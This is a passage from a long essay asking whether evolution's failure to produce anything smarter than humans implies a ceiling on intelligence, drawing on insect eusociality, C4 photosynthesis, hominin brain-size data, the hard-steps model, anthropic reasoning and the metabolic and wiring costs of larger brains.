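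Once an insect has a suitable nest, the last step to eusociality may be small. Wilson thinks a single gene variant that keeps daughters at home could be enough. Much of the behaviour is already there. When experimenters force normally solitary bees to share a nest, the bees divide up the foraging, tunnelling and guarding. In one Japanese species, slightly more than one nest in a thousand contains two cooperating females. One lays the eggs and guards the entrance while the other collects food. A guard can be valuable from the start. In one solitary wasp species, females feed their larvae bit by bit, so they have to keep reopening their burrows, and cuckoo flies destroy many of the eggs.

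Wilson once promoted the theory that kinship drives the evolution of colonies, but he told the Harvard Gazette that newer evidence had "turned everything upside down". Most biologists still think kinship is essential. Both sides think eusociality is rare largely because the circumstances that favour it are rare, so their dispute matters less here.

Season length is another such circumstance. In *A unified model of Hymenopteran preadaptations*, the route to eusociality starts in a climate that allows two broods a year, so that daughters from the first brood can help raise the second. Wilson describes two species of sweat bee that returned to solitary life after they came to depend on a few kinds of plant, which shortened their harvest. Flowering plants, which spread widely between about 130 and 100 million years ago, probably helped bees by supplying pollen and nectar over much of the year.

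The late appearance of flowers cannot explain why termites became social so late, because termites eat mostly wood and other dead plant matter. A change of diet prompted them to become social, according to research described in Nautilus' *Why Termite Kings Have Sluggish Sperm*. Trees had already existed for some 200 million years by then, but the termites' ancestors could not live on wood until they had the necessary gut microbes and a way to pass them on to nestmates.

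This weakens the objection from missing conditions. Insects don't control the climate or the chemistry of the atmosphere, so a delay caused by either would not show that evolution searches poorly. But a sting, a nest, a way of digesting wood and the habit of feeding larvae gradually are products of natural selection. If colonies came late because these traits came late, evolution was still slow, only at an earlier stage. Premise 2 does need correcting, because stinging wasps are probably only about 200 million years old. The group that produced ants and bees therefore did not have all the ingredients for colonies from the time of the first insects.

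### Bees that had the ingredients

The best test would be a group that had the supposed ingredients for a long time. Rehan, Leys and Schwarz (2012), in *A Mid-Cretaceous Origin of Sociality in Xylocopine Bees*, studied one such group, the subfamily of carpenter bees and their relatives. They used genes from 70 species to build a dated family tree, then inferred the habits of ancestors from those of living species. The common ancestor, about 100 million years ago, probably lived in groups of up to three females, with no permanent workers. The estimated probability that it was social at all is 82% or 99.7%, depending on the method.

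Social species in this subfamily have the features that theories of eusociality usually require: overlapping generations, a nest worth defending, relatives to cooperate with, and young that are better protected when adults cooperate. Yet true worker castes evolved only twice, both times within about the last 45 million years, after a delay of at least 55 million years. The lineage of honeybees and bumblebees went from solitary life to eusociality in at most ten million years.

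Rehan and colleagues conclude that the amount of time available does not explain when eusociality appears. If eusociality depended on slowly accumulating the right traits, they argue, we would expect origins to become more frequent towards the present, and they don't seem to. They suspect that each origin needed an unusual combination of circumstances. In the two species with true workers, a harsh environment may have made it hard for young females to leave and for subordinates to survive long enough to take over the nest, so these females would have lost little by becoming workers.

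A worker caste may not have been an improvement for most of these bees. If so, its absence for those 55 million years, even though the ingredients were present, does not show that evolution failed to find a better design. The subfamily has gone back to purely solitary nesting at least four times. Sweat bees evolved eusociality two or three times, depending on the study, and have lost it up to twelve times. A trait that is lost so often cannot be enormously advantageous everywhere, so premise 1 is too broad.

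Premise 1 also conflates the advantages of the finished design with those of its first version. Today's largest termite colonies have millions of members, but the first colony was probably a mother with a few daughters who stayed at home, and it had to do better than solitary neighbours in that form. Colonies have dominated most land habitats for at least 50 million years, according to Harvard Magazine, and the dates above show that they had already existed for at least 50 million years before that. The example therefore does support part of the argument, because the eventual advantages of colonies, like those of gene variants that help only in combination, came too late to influence selection on the early steps.

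### Other late arrivals

Plants provide a close comparison. The enzyme that captures carbon dioxide in photosynthesis often captures oxygen instead, which wastes energy. Maize, sugar cane and many tropical grasses avoid most of this waste by pumping carbon dioxide into the cells where the enzyme works, a method called C4 photosynthesis. This is another case where a few species have a large share of the total, as about 3% of plant species use C4 photosynthesis and they account for roughly a quarter of plant growth on land. It appeared only about 30 million years ago, more than 400 million years after plants first spread onto land. Since then it has evolved more than sixty times.

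Few biologists would attribute most of that delay to poor search. The pump uses energy, so it is worth having only when carbon dioxide is scarce or the weather is hot and dry, and carbon dioxide had been much more plentiful for most of the previous 200 million years. After it fell, one plant lineage after another evolved the pump. One difficulty is that carbon dioxide was also low about 300 million years ago, and nobody has found convincing signs of C4 plants from that time. Plants then may have lacked the right leaf structure. Overall, though, C4 seems to have evolved fairly readily once it gave plants an advantage.

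Eusociality is probably intermediate in how hard it is to evolve. It has evolved about a dozen times in insects, which suggests that it is not extraordinarily difficult under the right conditions. But it has evolved far fewer times than C4 photosynthesis, and carpenter bees show that a lineage can stay close to eusociality for a very long time without evolving it.

The choice of eusociality as an example may also be biased, since a person looking for evidence that evolution is slow will naturally pick something that came late. Suppose that ten great innovations all had the same average wait, T, and arrived at random. The slowest would take about 2.9T on average, so treating it as typical would overestimate the wait nearly threefold. A fair sample would include innovations that evolved repeatedly. Skeptic's *The Asteroid That Made a Mouse Into a Man* mentions powered flight, which evolved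 separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, and echolocation, which evolved in both bats and whales.

But a list of innovations is also biased in the other direction, because it includes only those that evolution found. Designs that would take five billion years to evolve on average are mostly missing, however useful they would have been. Kelly's example of the propeller on a fixed wing may be one of them. We can't tell how many others there are, and a much better brain could be among them. Even flight was slow to evolve in some groups, and vertebrates had lived on land for more than 100 million years before any of them flew. We can't calculate how far these two biases cancel, so it would be a mistake to choose a precise value of q by counting examples.

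### From insect colonies to minds

The possibility of missing conditions affects the four ceilings differently. To see why, split q into two parts:

q = c × f

Here c is the chance that conditions at some point made a much smarter animal leave more offspring, and f is the chance that natural selection would then have found the design. If, for illustration, c is 0.3 and f is 0.8, then q = cf = 0.24, and the absence of smarter animals favours a ceiling on brains in general by only 1.3 to 1. This ratio is close to 1 mostly because c is low, since f is assumed to be high.

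For the ceiling on what evolution could have reached from apes in the environments they actually lived in, a design that would have given no net advantage was never reachable, so c drops out and q equals f. With the same numbers, the absence of smarter animals now favours a ceiling by 5 to 1. The best objection to the insect argument therefore supports only the case for this lowest ceiling. If colonies were late because they gave no net advantage until conditions changed, smarter animals may be missing for the same reason, and their absence then shows even less about the limits of brains in general or of machines.

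Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* shows how easy it is to conflate the two ceilings. The essay follows the biologist John Maynard Smith in treating eusociality and language-based intelligence as the two most recent of eight great transitions in the history of life. It also proposes that the need for stable groups keeps intelligence fairly low throughout the living world. If that is true, c is small, because a cleverer animal that disrupted its group would leave fewer descendants. Like a limit set by the dangers of birth, this would explain why animals are not smarter without showing that brains in general, or computers, could not be.

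Evolution may also find improvements to intelligence more readily than improvements to eusociality. A colony requires some animals to stop breeding, which selection normally opposes, whereas a slightly better memory can benefit the individual that has it. Our ancestors' brains tripled in size without requiring any of them to give up breeding. Someone who thinks human intelligence is near an upper bound could therefore reasonably argue that f is higher for intelligence than for insect colonies, and nothing about termites or bees would refute this.

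Anyone who took the lack of smarter animals as strong evidence for a ceiling should therefore give it less weight, particularly as evidence for a ceiling on machines. But the argument can't turn it into evidence against a ceiling, because q is a probability and so 1/(1 − q) is never less than one. Even if q were zero, someone who gave a ceiling a 20% chance for other reasons would still give it 20%.

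## If humans were the first to build a civilization, why expect them to be the best possible?

There may be no animals smarter than us because we were the first to build a civilization. Suppose that intelligence rises slowly in some lineage until its members can just manage to build one. Once they do, farming, writing and machinery change their lives far faster than natural selection can change their brains. A few thousand years later they are still about as intelligent as the founders, who were barely intelligent enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this conclusion about humans in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, suggesting that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*).

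### How little time civilization has had

Hominins are the species on our side of the split from chimpanzees. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, their brains grew over the past three million years from about 450 millilitres, much the same as a great ape's, to between 1,350 and 1,500 in modern humans and Neanderthals. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, give these averages (the dates are approximate):

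| Species | When it lived | Average brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | today | 405 ml |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago | 446 ml |
| *Homo ergaster* | 1.9 to 1.4 million years ago | 825 ml |
| *Homo erectus* in Asia | 1.8 to 0.1 million years ago | 959 ml |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 700,000 to 200,000 years ago | 1,227 ml |
| Neanderthals | 400,000 to 40,000 years ago | 1,415 ml |
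| *Homo sapiens* in the ice age | before 12,000 years ago | 1,499 ml |
| *Homo sapiens* today | today | 1,330 ml |

Farming started about 12,000 years ago, or roughly 450 generations. At the average rate of the past three million years, brains would have grown by about 4 ml since then. Even at the faster rate of the last 700,000 years, they would have grown by only about 9 ml, while the brain volumes of healthy adults today can differ by several hundred ml. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* uses a computer model of brain evolution that divides the history of our genus into about 250 steps of 11,500 years each, so the entire period since farming began is roughly one step.

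People can't have become much more intelligent than the founders of civilization in so short a time, but the founders may have been above the minimum needed to build one. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. That timing would be odd if farming had depended on people becoming more intelligent. The last requirement was more likely a steadier climate, in which case the founders had more ability than they needed. The excess was limited, though, because 300,000 years is only a tenth of the time that hominin brains took to triple in size.

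Technically Exists then argues that we are probably far below the maximum, because it would be a coincidence if the least intelligence that could start a civilization were also the most that physics allows. This argument is persuasive for machines, since nothing connects those two levels. It is weaker for the lowest of the four ceilings, the limit on how intelligent evolution could have made the descendants of apes. Suppose that each lineage has its own ceiling and that high ceilings are rare. Most lineages that pass the threshold for civilization will then have a ceiling only slightly above it, just as most people over two metres tall are only a few centimetres over.

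### Had brains stopped improving?

Fossils don't suggest that brains had stopped improving before farming began. If they had, humans could be at both the minimum intelligence needed for civilization and the limit of what evolution could produce. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 skulls, allowing for differences in body size and uncertainty about the family tree. They found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in the more recent ones, whereas growth would normally slow as a trait approached a limit.

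*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* describes uneven growth in hominin brain size. Brains stayed the same size from about 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew for half a million years, stopped growing until 700,000 years ago, and then grew again until about 10,000 years ago. Someone measuring skulls near the end of the second pause would have seen no growth for almost 800,000 years and might reasonably have concluded that the hominin brain had reached its limit.

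Since then brains have shrunk. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the loss over the last 10,000 years at 100 to 150 ml, about a tenth of the total, and *Shrunken Social Brains?* reports that it happened around the world and was larger than smaller bodies would explain. The shrinkage is hard to interpret as a loss of intelligence, because people invented writing and calculus during the same period. Volume is also a crude measure of intelligence. Neanderthals had larger brains on average than people do now, and *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species from Indonesia, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 ml. Tattersall and colleagues think that modern thought began with the invention of language, in brains that were already capable of it, and departed from the long trend towards larger brains.

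Ancient DNA offers a more direct test of whether selection had stopped. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. It tests whether the frequency of each of 9.7 million variants kept moving in one direction by more than migration and chance would explain. It also calculates polygenic scores, which add up many variants, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with a trait in living people. The average polygenic score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations in 10,000 years, mostly before about 2,000 years ago. Variants associated with brain volume showed no such trend.

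The rise of 0.74 standard deviations is in the genetic score, which predicts intelligence test results only weakly. If the score accounted for 5% of the variation in results, the rise would correspond to about 2.5 IQ points, compared with 11 for a rise of the same size in IQ itself. It is also unclear which trait selection was acting on. There are no intelligence test results from the Bronze Age, and Akbari and colleagues point out that the variants for higher test results overlap heavily with those that protect against diabetes. The anthropologist John Hawks adds in *How human evolution has been speeding up* that scores based on living people may be inaccurate for ancient people, because the variants that people inherit together have changed.

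So selection on genes that affect the brain had not stopped, even if its target is unclear. Hawks argues that human evolution in general has sped up over the last 40,000 years, because people entered and created new environments, and because a population more than a hundred times larger produced more useful mutations. But selection can also reverse direction. In Iceland over the past century, it lowered the genetic score for years of schooling. A trait can decline even when it is far below its upper limit, if people who have more of it have fewer children.

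### Did language put an end to selection?

The writer James Miles, whose Philosophy Now essay puts humans at the top, starts from much the same event as Bostrom. Clever primates are good at cheating one another, so their groups stay small. Baboon groups seldom exceed a couple of hundred members, and chimpanzee and bonobo groups rarely exceed one hundred. Miles argues that advanced thought needs far larger groups, with a complex division of labour and learning that accumulates over generations. Language, the last of John Maynard Smith's great transitions, made such groups possible because shared ideas could hold strangers together.

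Miles then argues that once culture binds a group together, further gains in intelligence become "invisible to natural selection", so they never evolve. By this argument, any aliens would have stopped at the same point, with an average IQ of about 100.

But natural selection continues wherever inherited differences affect how many children survive, and culture often creates new differences of this kind. Genetic variants that let adults digest milk became more common after people began keeping dairy animals. The scores that Akbari and colleagues tracked kept changing for thousands of years after farming began, long after the first languages appeared. The figure for aliens is also uninformative, because testers set the average IQ of any population at 100 by convention.

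Even if selection for intelligence had stopped once humans had language, human intelligence would not necessarily be at a maximum. It would have stayed at about the level that language required, which is close to what Bostrom concludes.

Miles limits the claim at one point to what the universe can reach "naturally", but elsewhere rules out much higher intellects altogether. The reasoning supports only the narrower claim, because a breeder, a genetic engineer or a computer designer does not have to wait for smarter people to have more children. Miles worries that AI would lack compassion, but gives no reason why a machine's intelligence would stop at the human level.

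### What ape evolution was selecting for

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Richard Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, argues that chimpanzee evolution did not mainly select for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. The skills a chimpanzee needs overlap only partly with these. Some simple changes might therefore make chimpanzees much better at them, but nothing in a chimpanzee's life would have caused such changes to spread. Passing on knowledge also helps the group more than the individual who shares it, and selection acts mostly on individuals.

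*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives other reasons why only a small share of selection goes toward intelligence. Much of selection goes into contests such as the one between immune systems and parasites, and learning better is worth less to an animal that will probably die young. If Christiano is right, the abilities behind science have been under strong selection for a few million years at most, compared with several hundred million for vision. We would then expect much room for improvement even within a brain built like ours.

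Ngo is only partly convinced, and considers three explanations for why other animals have so little culture. Ngo gives a 45% chance that the most important is Christiano's, that selection did not favour culture directly. Ngo gives 40% to the explanation that advanced culture is of little use to a species until its other mental abilities are good enough, and 15% to the explanation that cultural skills are too complex for such a species to evolve.

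Simple arithmetic shows how culture could suddenly become useful. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the first mistake comes on average at copy number

1 / (1 − *p*)

If a skill is copied correctly 90% of the time, it goes wrong at about the tenth copy. At 95% it goes wrong at about the twentieth, and at 99% at about the hundredth. A species of slightly better imitators can therefore keep far more of what its ancestors learned. If this is why culture took off, then culture was not worth much until copying became accurate, and ape evolution did not miss an easy improvement. That would weaken Christiano's reason for expecting that intelligence can go higher than ours.

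Ngo imagines somebody breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilization. If Christiano is right, their progress would be much steadier than ours was. Ngo leans slightly towards thinking it would be about as abrupt as ours. The maize and mouse experiments show that deliberate selection can change a trait greatly, but nobody has tried it on anything like culture.

### If culture made the difference

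*Limits to Learning*, an essay that draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, attributes human achievement almost entirely to culture. People learn almost everything clever they do, from counting to building rockets, by copying others. The Romans were no less intelligent than we are, yet Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years without coming up with a better system. Arctic explorers starved in places where the Inuit lived comfortably, because the explorers did not know how to build igloos, make the right clothes or hunt the local animals. The essay describes the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans as "small to none". Crows, elephants, dolphins and octopuses had all reached a similar level, and humans were just the first to start accumulating what they learned.

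Taken literally, this can't be right. Apes raised in human homes, with human teachers, have learned some signs or symbols, but none has come close to the language of an ordinary three-year-old. The essay itself lists larger brains, a longer childhood and an inborn urge to imitate among our genetic adaptations to culture. These are all differences between individual humans and individual apes. If intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills, as François Chollet defines it, a child who can pick up a language by listening is much more intelligent than a chimpanzee that can't.

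A moderate version of the view is more plausible, and it changes what we can infer from the gap between humans and apes. If most of that gap appeared because copying became accurate enough for knowledge to build up, it reflects a change that can happen only once. In that case, our progress from termite-fishing sticks to spacecraft with a brain three times as large is not good evidence that another modest improvement would take us just as far again.

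Collective achievements such as spacecraft are poor evidence of how close any individual human brain is to an upper bound. Spacecraft are the work of a great many people over many centuries, and one person starting from nothing would probably never invent counting to a hundred.

*Limits to Learning* also argues that extra intelligence would bring people or machines little without extra experience. That limits what a smarter mind could do with its extra intelligence, but does not show that such a mind is impossible.

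### Hard steps

Humans may also owe their place to luck. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that we appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out his reasoning. If intelligent observers typically evolved in far less time than a star lasts, we should have appeared much earlier. If they typically took about as long as a star lasts, that would be a strange coincidence, because nuclear fusion in the Sun has nothing to do with the pace of evolution. Carter concluded that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than any star allows, and that we find ourselves on an extremely lucky planet because observers evolve only on such planets.

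The luck would lie in one or more hard steps, changes so improbable that the expected wait for each is longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps, one after another, by time *t* grows in proportion to *t*ⁿ. Among planets that complete them within a habitable period *T*, the share that have finished by time *t* is therefore

(*t* / *T*)ⁿ

and the average finishing time is *n*/(*n* + 1) of the period. With four hard steps, the average comes 80% of the way through. Carter thought we were about halfway and so allowed for only one or two. More recent models suggest that plants will die out in 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, which puts us at 70% to 80% and allows for more. The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Too many would be a poor fit, however. The economist Robin Hanson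 calculated that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years left, only 21% of planets that produce intelligence would have done so as early as Earth.

We can't tell how hard each step was from when it happened. Shulman and Bostrom quote Hanson's analogy of a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about burglars who succeed. For those burglars, the two easy locks take about their usual time, but the three hard ones take roughly a quarter of an hour each, as would a lock that normally took a million years.

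Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg, Drexler and Bonsall developed the argument in a paper, concluding from the dates of four transitions (the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) that intelligent life is rare. They also identified findings that would each overturn this conclusion: a second, independent origin of life on Earth, evidence that life began within about ten million years of the planet becoming habitable, or a habitable period ten times longer than expected. The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver, who reviewed the paper for Inference (2022), objects that these transitions are peculiar to our own ancestry. He suggests that using their dates to predict evolution elsewhere is like using the history of English to predict when the same vowel change will happen on another planet.

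Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. Carter had seen no reason why intelligence should have been delayed if it evolves easily, but they argue that Earth's environment could not support it earlier. The Space Review's *Evolving intelligent life took billions of years* explains that 90% of the planet's history had passed before the air held enough oxygen for humans. The environment may have been unsuitable for complex cells for up to half of that history. On this account, each step came fairly soon after conditions allowed it.

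Each candidate for a hard step seems to have happened only once. That may be because it was improbable, but earlier examples may also have died out without leaving fossils, or the first lineage to succeed may have taken the resources that others needed. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. The five candidates are spaced fairly evenly, as the model predicts, with gaps that differ by a factor of only two or three.

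### What every observer would find

Shulman and Bostrom warn that our own existence does not show that evolution is good at producing intelligence. Every civilization would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet, whether this happened on nearly every planet with life or on only one in 10^1000.

Philosophers disagree about how to allow for this. In one thought experiment, a coin toss decides whether ten people or a thousand will exist, each in a numbered room, and you wake up in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you treat yourself as a random pick from everyone who exists. You were certain to be in those rooms if there are ten people but had only a 1% chance if there are a thousand, so the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of ten. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for the larger population, by 100 to 1, so the odds are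 even again.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because there would then be more observers like us. If we use only the self-sampling assumption, we can't tell from our existence how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, so we need other evidence.

Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants became clever separately too. Our existence as observers doesn't guarantee that clever animals would evolve outside our own ancestry, so this level of intelligence is probably not very hard to reach from a simple nervous system. Shulman sees three possibilities: human intelligence may also evolve fairly easily, the step from a crow's or a chimpanzee's level to ours may be hard,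 or the wormlike ancestor may have been unusually lucky to have a kind of brain that was easy to extend.

Shulman and Bostrom also infer that there was at most one hard step in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. If there were six hard steps in all and human intelligence was the last, the model would place the other five at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of those five fell in the final six million years is about 0.7%.

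The fact that evolution hasn't produced anything much smarter than humans is only weak evidence of a ceiling on what it could have reached from apes. If human intelligence was a hard step, we shouldn't expect evolution to have taken another one already. If it evolved soon after conditions became suitable, there has been little time for anything better. In both cases, evolution is unlikely to have found a much smarter design by now, even if one were possible.

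The first civilization also makes it harder for another species to build a later one. Humans have outlasted every other hominin and taken over the role of dominant tool-user. The first species to build a civilization on a planet will probably find no smarter species there, whether or not one could have evolved.

We can't infer from any of this how good a brain or a machine could be if someone designed it. Evolved intelligence may be far below what is possible, whether it arises on one planet in a trillion or on every planet with enough oxygen.

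Several distant lineages evolved roughly the intelligence of a crow or an ape and went no further. One lineage of apes has since tripled the size of its brain, although three million years ago the plateau would have looked like good evidence that animal brains had reached their limit.

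## Which costs kept the human brain from growing further?

Growing a larger brain seems fairly easy genetically. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* (Arold, 2021) describes the human brain as roughly a scaled-up primate brain, which reaches its size mainly because its rapid fetal growth continues into infancy. In mice, changing the activity of a single gene can produce a primate-like increase in the cells from which neurons develop. Human brains therefore probably stopped growing because a still larger brain would have left our ancestors with fewer children, rather than because suitable mutations were lacking. The disadvantages of a larger brain are the best biological evidence for a ceiling, because several of them follow from physics and would affect any brain made of neurons.

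### Food, birth and childhood

The brain makes up about 2% of a person's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011). That is roughly 20 watts, or 410 kilocalories a day. Doubling the amount of this tissue would raise the body's resting energy needs by a fifth, even during famines. The burden would be greater for newborns, whose brains already use 60% to 65% of their energy.

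Brains use a lot of energy, and animals seem to keep them small when they don't need larger ones. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, give the example of bats that hunt in uncluttered places, which have relatively small brains. But an animal can fuel a larger brain by eating richer food, cooking it or hunting in groups, and Arold points out that cleverer animals are better at finding ways to do this. So the brain's energy use explains why extra tissue had to be useful, but not why it stopped being useful enough at around 1,400 millilitres.

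Birth is the other familiar obstacle, because the baby's head has to pass through the pelvis, and walking upright is thought to favour a narrow one. Human babies partly avoid this problem by being born with brains a little under a third of adult size, compared with about 40% in chimpanzees. More growth after birth would allow a larger adult brain, but would probably also lengthen childhood, which used to be very dangerous. If 2% of young people died each year, delaying adulthood by five years would kill nearly 10% of each generation before they could have children. That loss is about three times the 3% reproductive advantage that counts as large for a mutation, so the extra intelligence would have had to be extremely valuable to outweigh it.

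The danger of childbirth is well documented, but its cause is less certain. Some anthropologists doubt that wider hips would make walking much less efficient. They suspect that birth happens when it does because the mother's body cannot supply energy any faster. If so, the limit on brain size at birth is largely another energy limit.

### Why larger brains are slower

A neuron sends signals along a fibre called an axon. Larger brains need longer axons, so signals take longer to arrive unless the axons also get thicker. But doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses and makes its signals only about 40% faster, because speed rises with the square root of width.

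Suppose a brain became twice as long, wide and high, which would give it eight times the volume, and signals still had to cross it in the same time. Their speed would have to double, so each axon would have to be four times as wide as well as twice as long. The space it filled would grow by a factor of

length × width² = 2 × 4² = 32

Each axon would thus take up 32 times the space, but the brain would be only eight times as large. Axons with a fatty coating called myelin would need less extra space, since their speed rises roughly in proportion to their width. But each would still take up eight times the space, so the larger brain could fit no more of them than before, no matter how many neurons it had gained.

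Keeping the neurons connected is harder still. If a brain has 100 times as many neurons and each stays connected to the same share of the others, the number of connections rises 10,000-fold. Larger brains are instead divided into more specialised areas, with many connections inside each area and few between them, but axons still take up a growing share of the volume. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi thinks much of the apparent sophistication of large brains is a way of coping with this problem rather than a sign that they are smarter.

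These anatomical trends are well established across many species, but the evidence that they limit human intelligence is weaker. In 2009, one research team found that people with more direct routes between brain areas tended to have higher IQs, and another found that people whose brain areas communicated faster had better working memory. The second team tested only 29 people, and neither result shows that the wiring caused the differences in IQ or memory.

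### Elephants and whales

Elephants and some whales have brains of five kilograms or more, compared with about 1.4 in humans, but part of a large animal's brain monitors its extra skin and controls its extra muscle. Across mammals, brain weight rises with roughly the ¾ power of body weight, so an animal 16 times as heavy as another has a brain about eight times as heavy. The human brain is 7.5 times as heavy as this rule predicts, a bottlenose dolphin's is 5.3 times as heavy, and an ox's is half as heavy.

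The number of neurons added as brains get heavier also varies between groups of animals. In rodents, doubling the brain's mass adds only about 60% more neurons, because the neurons get larger. In primates, it roughly doubles the number. At these rates, having ten times as many neurons requires a brain ten times as heavy in a primate and about thirty times as heavy in a rodent. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

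Elephants have about three times as many neurons as we do, but most of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* puts the number in the neocortex, the part most involved in reasoning, at about 6 billion in elephants and 20 billion in humans. The long-finned pilot whale doesn't fit the explanation that humans are more intelligent because they have more neurons in the neocortex, since it has an estimated 37 billion there.

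The neuroscientist Gerhard Roth thinks intelligence depends on how fast neurons communicate as well as how many there are. In whales and elephants, neurons are further apart than in humans and signals travel more slowly. Whales also have no hands and cannot make fire or keep records, so they could not build a civilization even if each whale were very clever. People are probably smarter than pilot whales, although nobody has given both a fair test of general intelligence. But evolution can produce a neocortex with more neurons than ours, because the pilot whale has one.

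### Why neurons can't simply shrink

Smaller neurons would fit closer together, which would shorten the distances between them. The obstacle is noise. Neurons produce signals by opening tiny valves called ion channels, which let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. Each channel is so small that heat alone can knock it open or shut. A stiffer channel would be more reliable but would take more energy to open, so neurons rely on large numbers of unreliable channels whose errors mostly cancel out. If *n* channels open independently, the typical error as a share of the signal is proportional to

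1 / √*n*

An axon with a quarter as many channels is therefore about twice as noisy.

The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated how thin an axon could get before noise made it useless. In an axon about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, hundreds of times thinner than a hair, one ion channel opening by accident can set off a pulse. The thinnest axons in the brain probably produce about six false pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

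This is the most convincing evidence that part of the brain is close to a physical limit, and that limit should apply to a crow or an octopus as much as to a person. But it only restricts how thin an axon can be. Laughlin doubts that brains face any hard limit comparable to the speed of light, and instead expects further investment in a brain to bring diminishing returns.

### Would a better memory make us worse at something else?

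Geneticists have bred mice with better memories by giving their brains more of a certain receptor. Wild animals don't seem to have this small change, which is strange if it is so useful. Some psychologists conclude that improvements to memory or attention usually have hidden drawbacks, and that natural selection has already produced a good compromise.

Attention shows how such a compromise could arise. Suppose that working on a task for *t* seconds brings a reward of 1 − e^(−0.6*t*), so most of the benefit comes early, and that switching to another task takes five seconds. The average reward per second is

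(1 − e^(−0.6*t*)) / (*t* + 5)

A person earns the most by switching after 2.9 seconds, and would earn 36% less by concentrating for ten seconds each time. A drug that improves concentration should therefore help people who are easily distracted and hinder people who already concentrate for long enough.

Some drug experiments fit this prediction. In a 2005 experiment, modafinil, which keeps people awake, improved performance only among those with lower IQs. In a 2009 experiment, amphetamine helped low scorers on a word-association test and worsened the performance of high scorers. Part of this pattern could be an artefact, because people who score unusually low or high in one session tend to score closer to average in the next.

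Exceptional memories can also cause trouble. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit but who was bad at recognising faces because he noticed every change of expression. Some savants have one outstanding ability and severe difficulties elsewhere. These cases are rare, and they do not show that an excellent memory has to be harmful. The attention example also leaves room for improvement, because it gives the best fixed time to spend on each task, and a mind that was better at judging when to switch could outperform it.

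People who are good at one kind of mental task also tend to be good at others. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay that replies to Kevin Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, cites this against Hoel's picture of the mind as a set of sliders in which raising one usually lowers another. The argument is good but not decisive. Richer people tend to have both larger houses and better cars, even though money spent on a house can't be spent on a car. Similarly, some people may have healthier brains overall, which would hide a real trade-off between memory and reasoning.

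Breeding experiments provide better evidence, since they change an ability and show what else changes with it. *The quick are the dead* describes several. Fruit flies bred to learn better had shorter lives and competed less well as larvae. Guppies bred for large brains did better on a number test but tended to have fewer offspring, although they survived better among predators. Male worms bred to learn smells survived less well but fathered more young. So better learning often does bring disadvantages, at least in small animals, but whether they outweigh the benefits depends on the circumstances.

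Studies of differences between individual animals are harder to interpret. Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, reviewed 45 studies covering 211 relationships between mental performance and survival or reproduction. More than 70% of the relationships were not statistically significant, and in most of the rest the smarter animals did better. *The quick are the dead*, by contrast, reports that pheasants that were slow to reverse something they had learned survived longer in the wild.

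This result is compatible with the trade-off theory. If selection has brought an ability to its best level, small differences in it should barely affect the number of offspring. Many of the studies may also have been too small to find an effect, because most research of this kind follows animals for only two or three years, according to *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition*.

*The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* describes a rival explanation for why high intelligence is not universal. According to this theory, so many genes affect intelligence that new harmful mutations appear as fast as selection can remove the old ones. If that is right, a person with fewer of these mutations could be smarter without giving anything up.

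### Is high intelligence usually a disadvantage?

Arold goes further than the trade-off theory and suggests that human-like intelligence, defined as the kind that makes a technological society possible, is a disadvantage under most conditions. Tool use, social learning and complex communication have all evolved repeatedly, and physical demands such as energy seem manageable, yet only one lineage has developed human-like intelligence. Arold therefore looks for a disadvantage that comes from intelligence itself.

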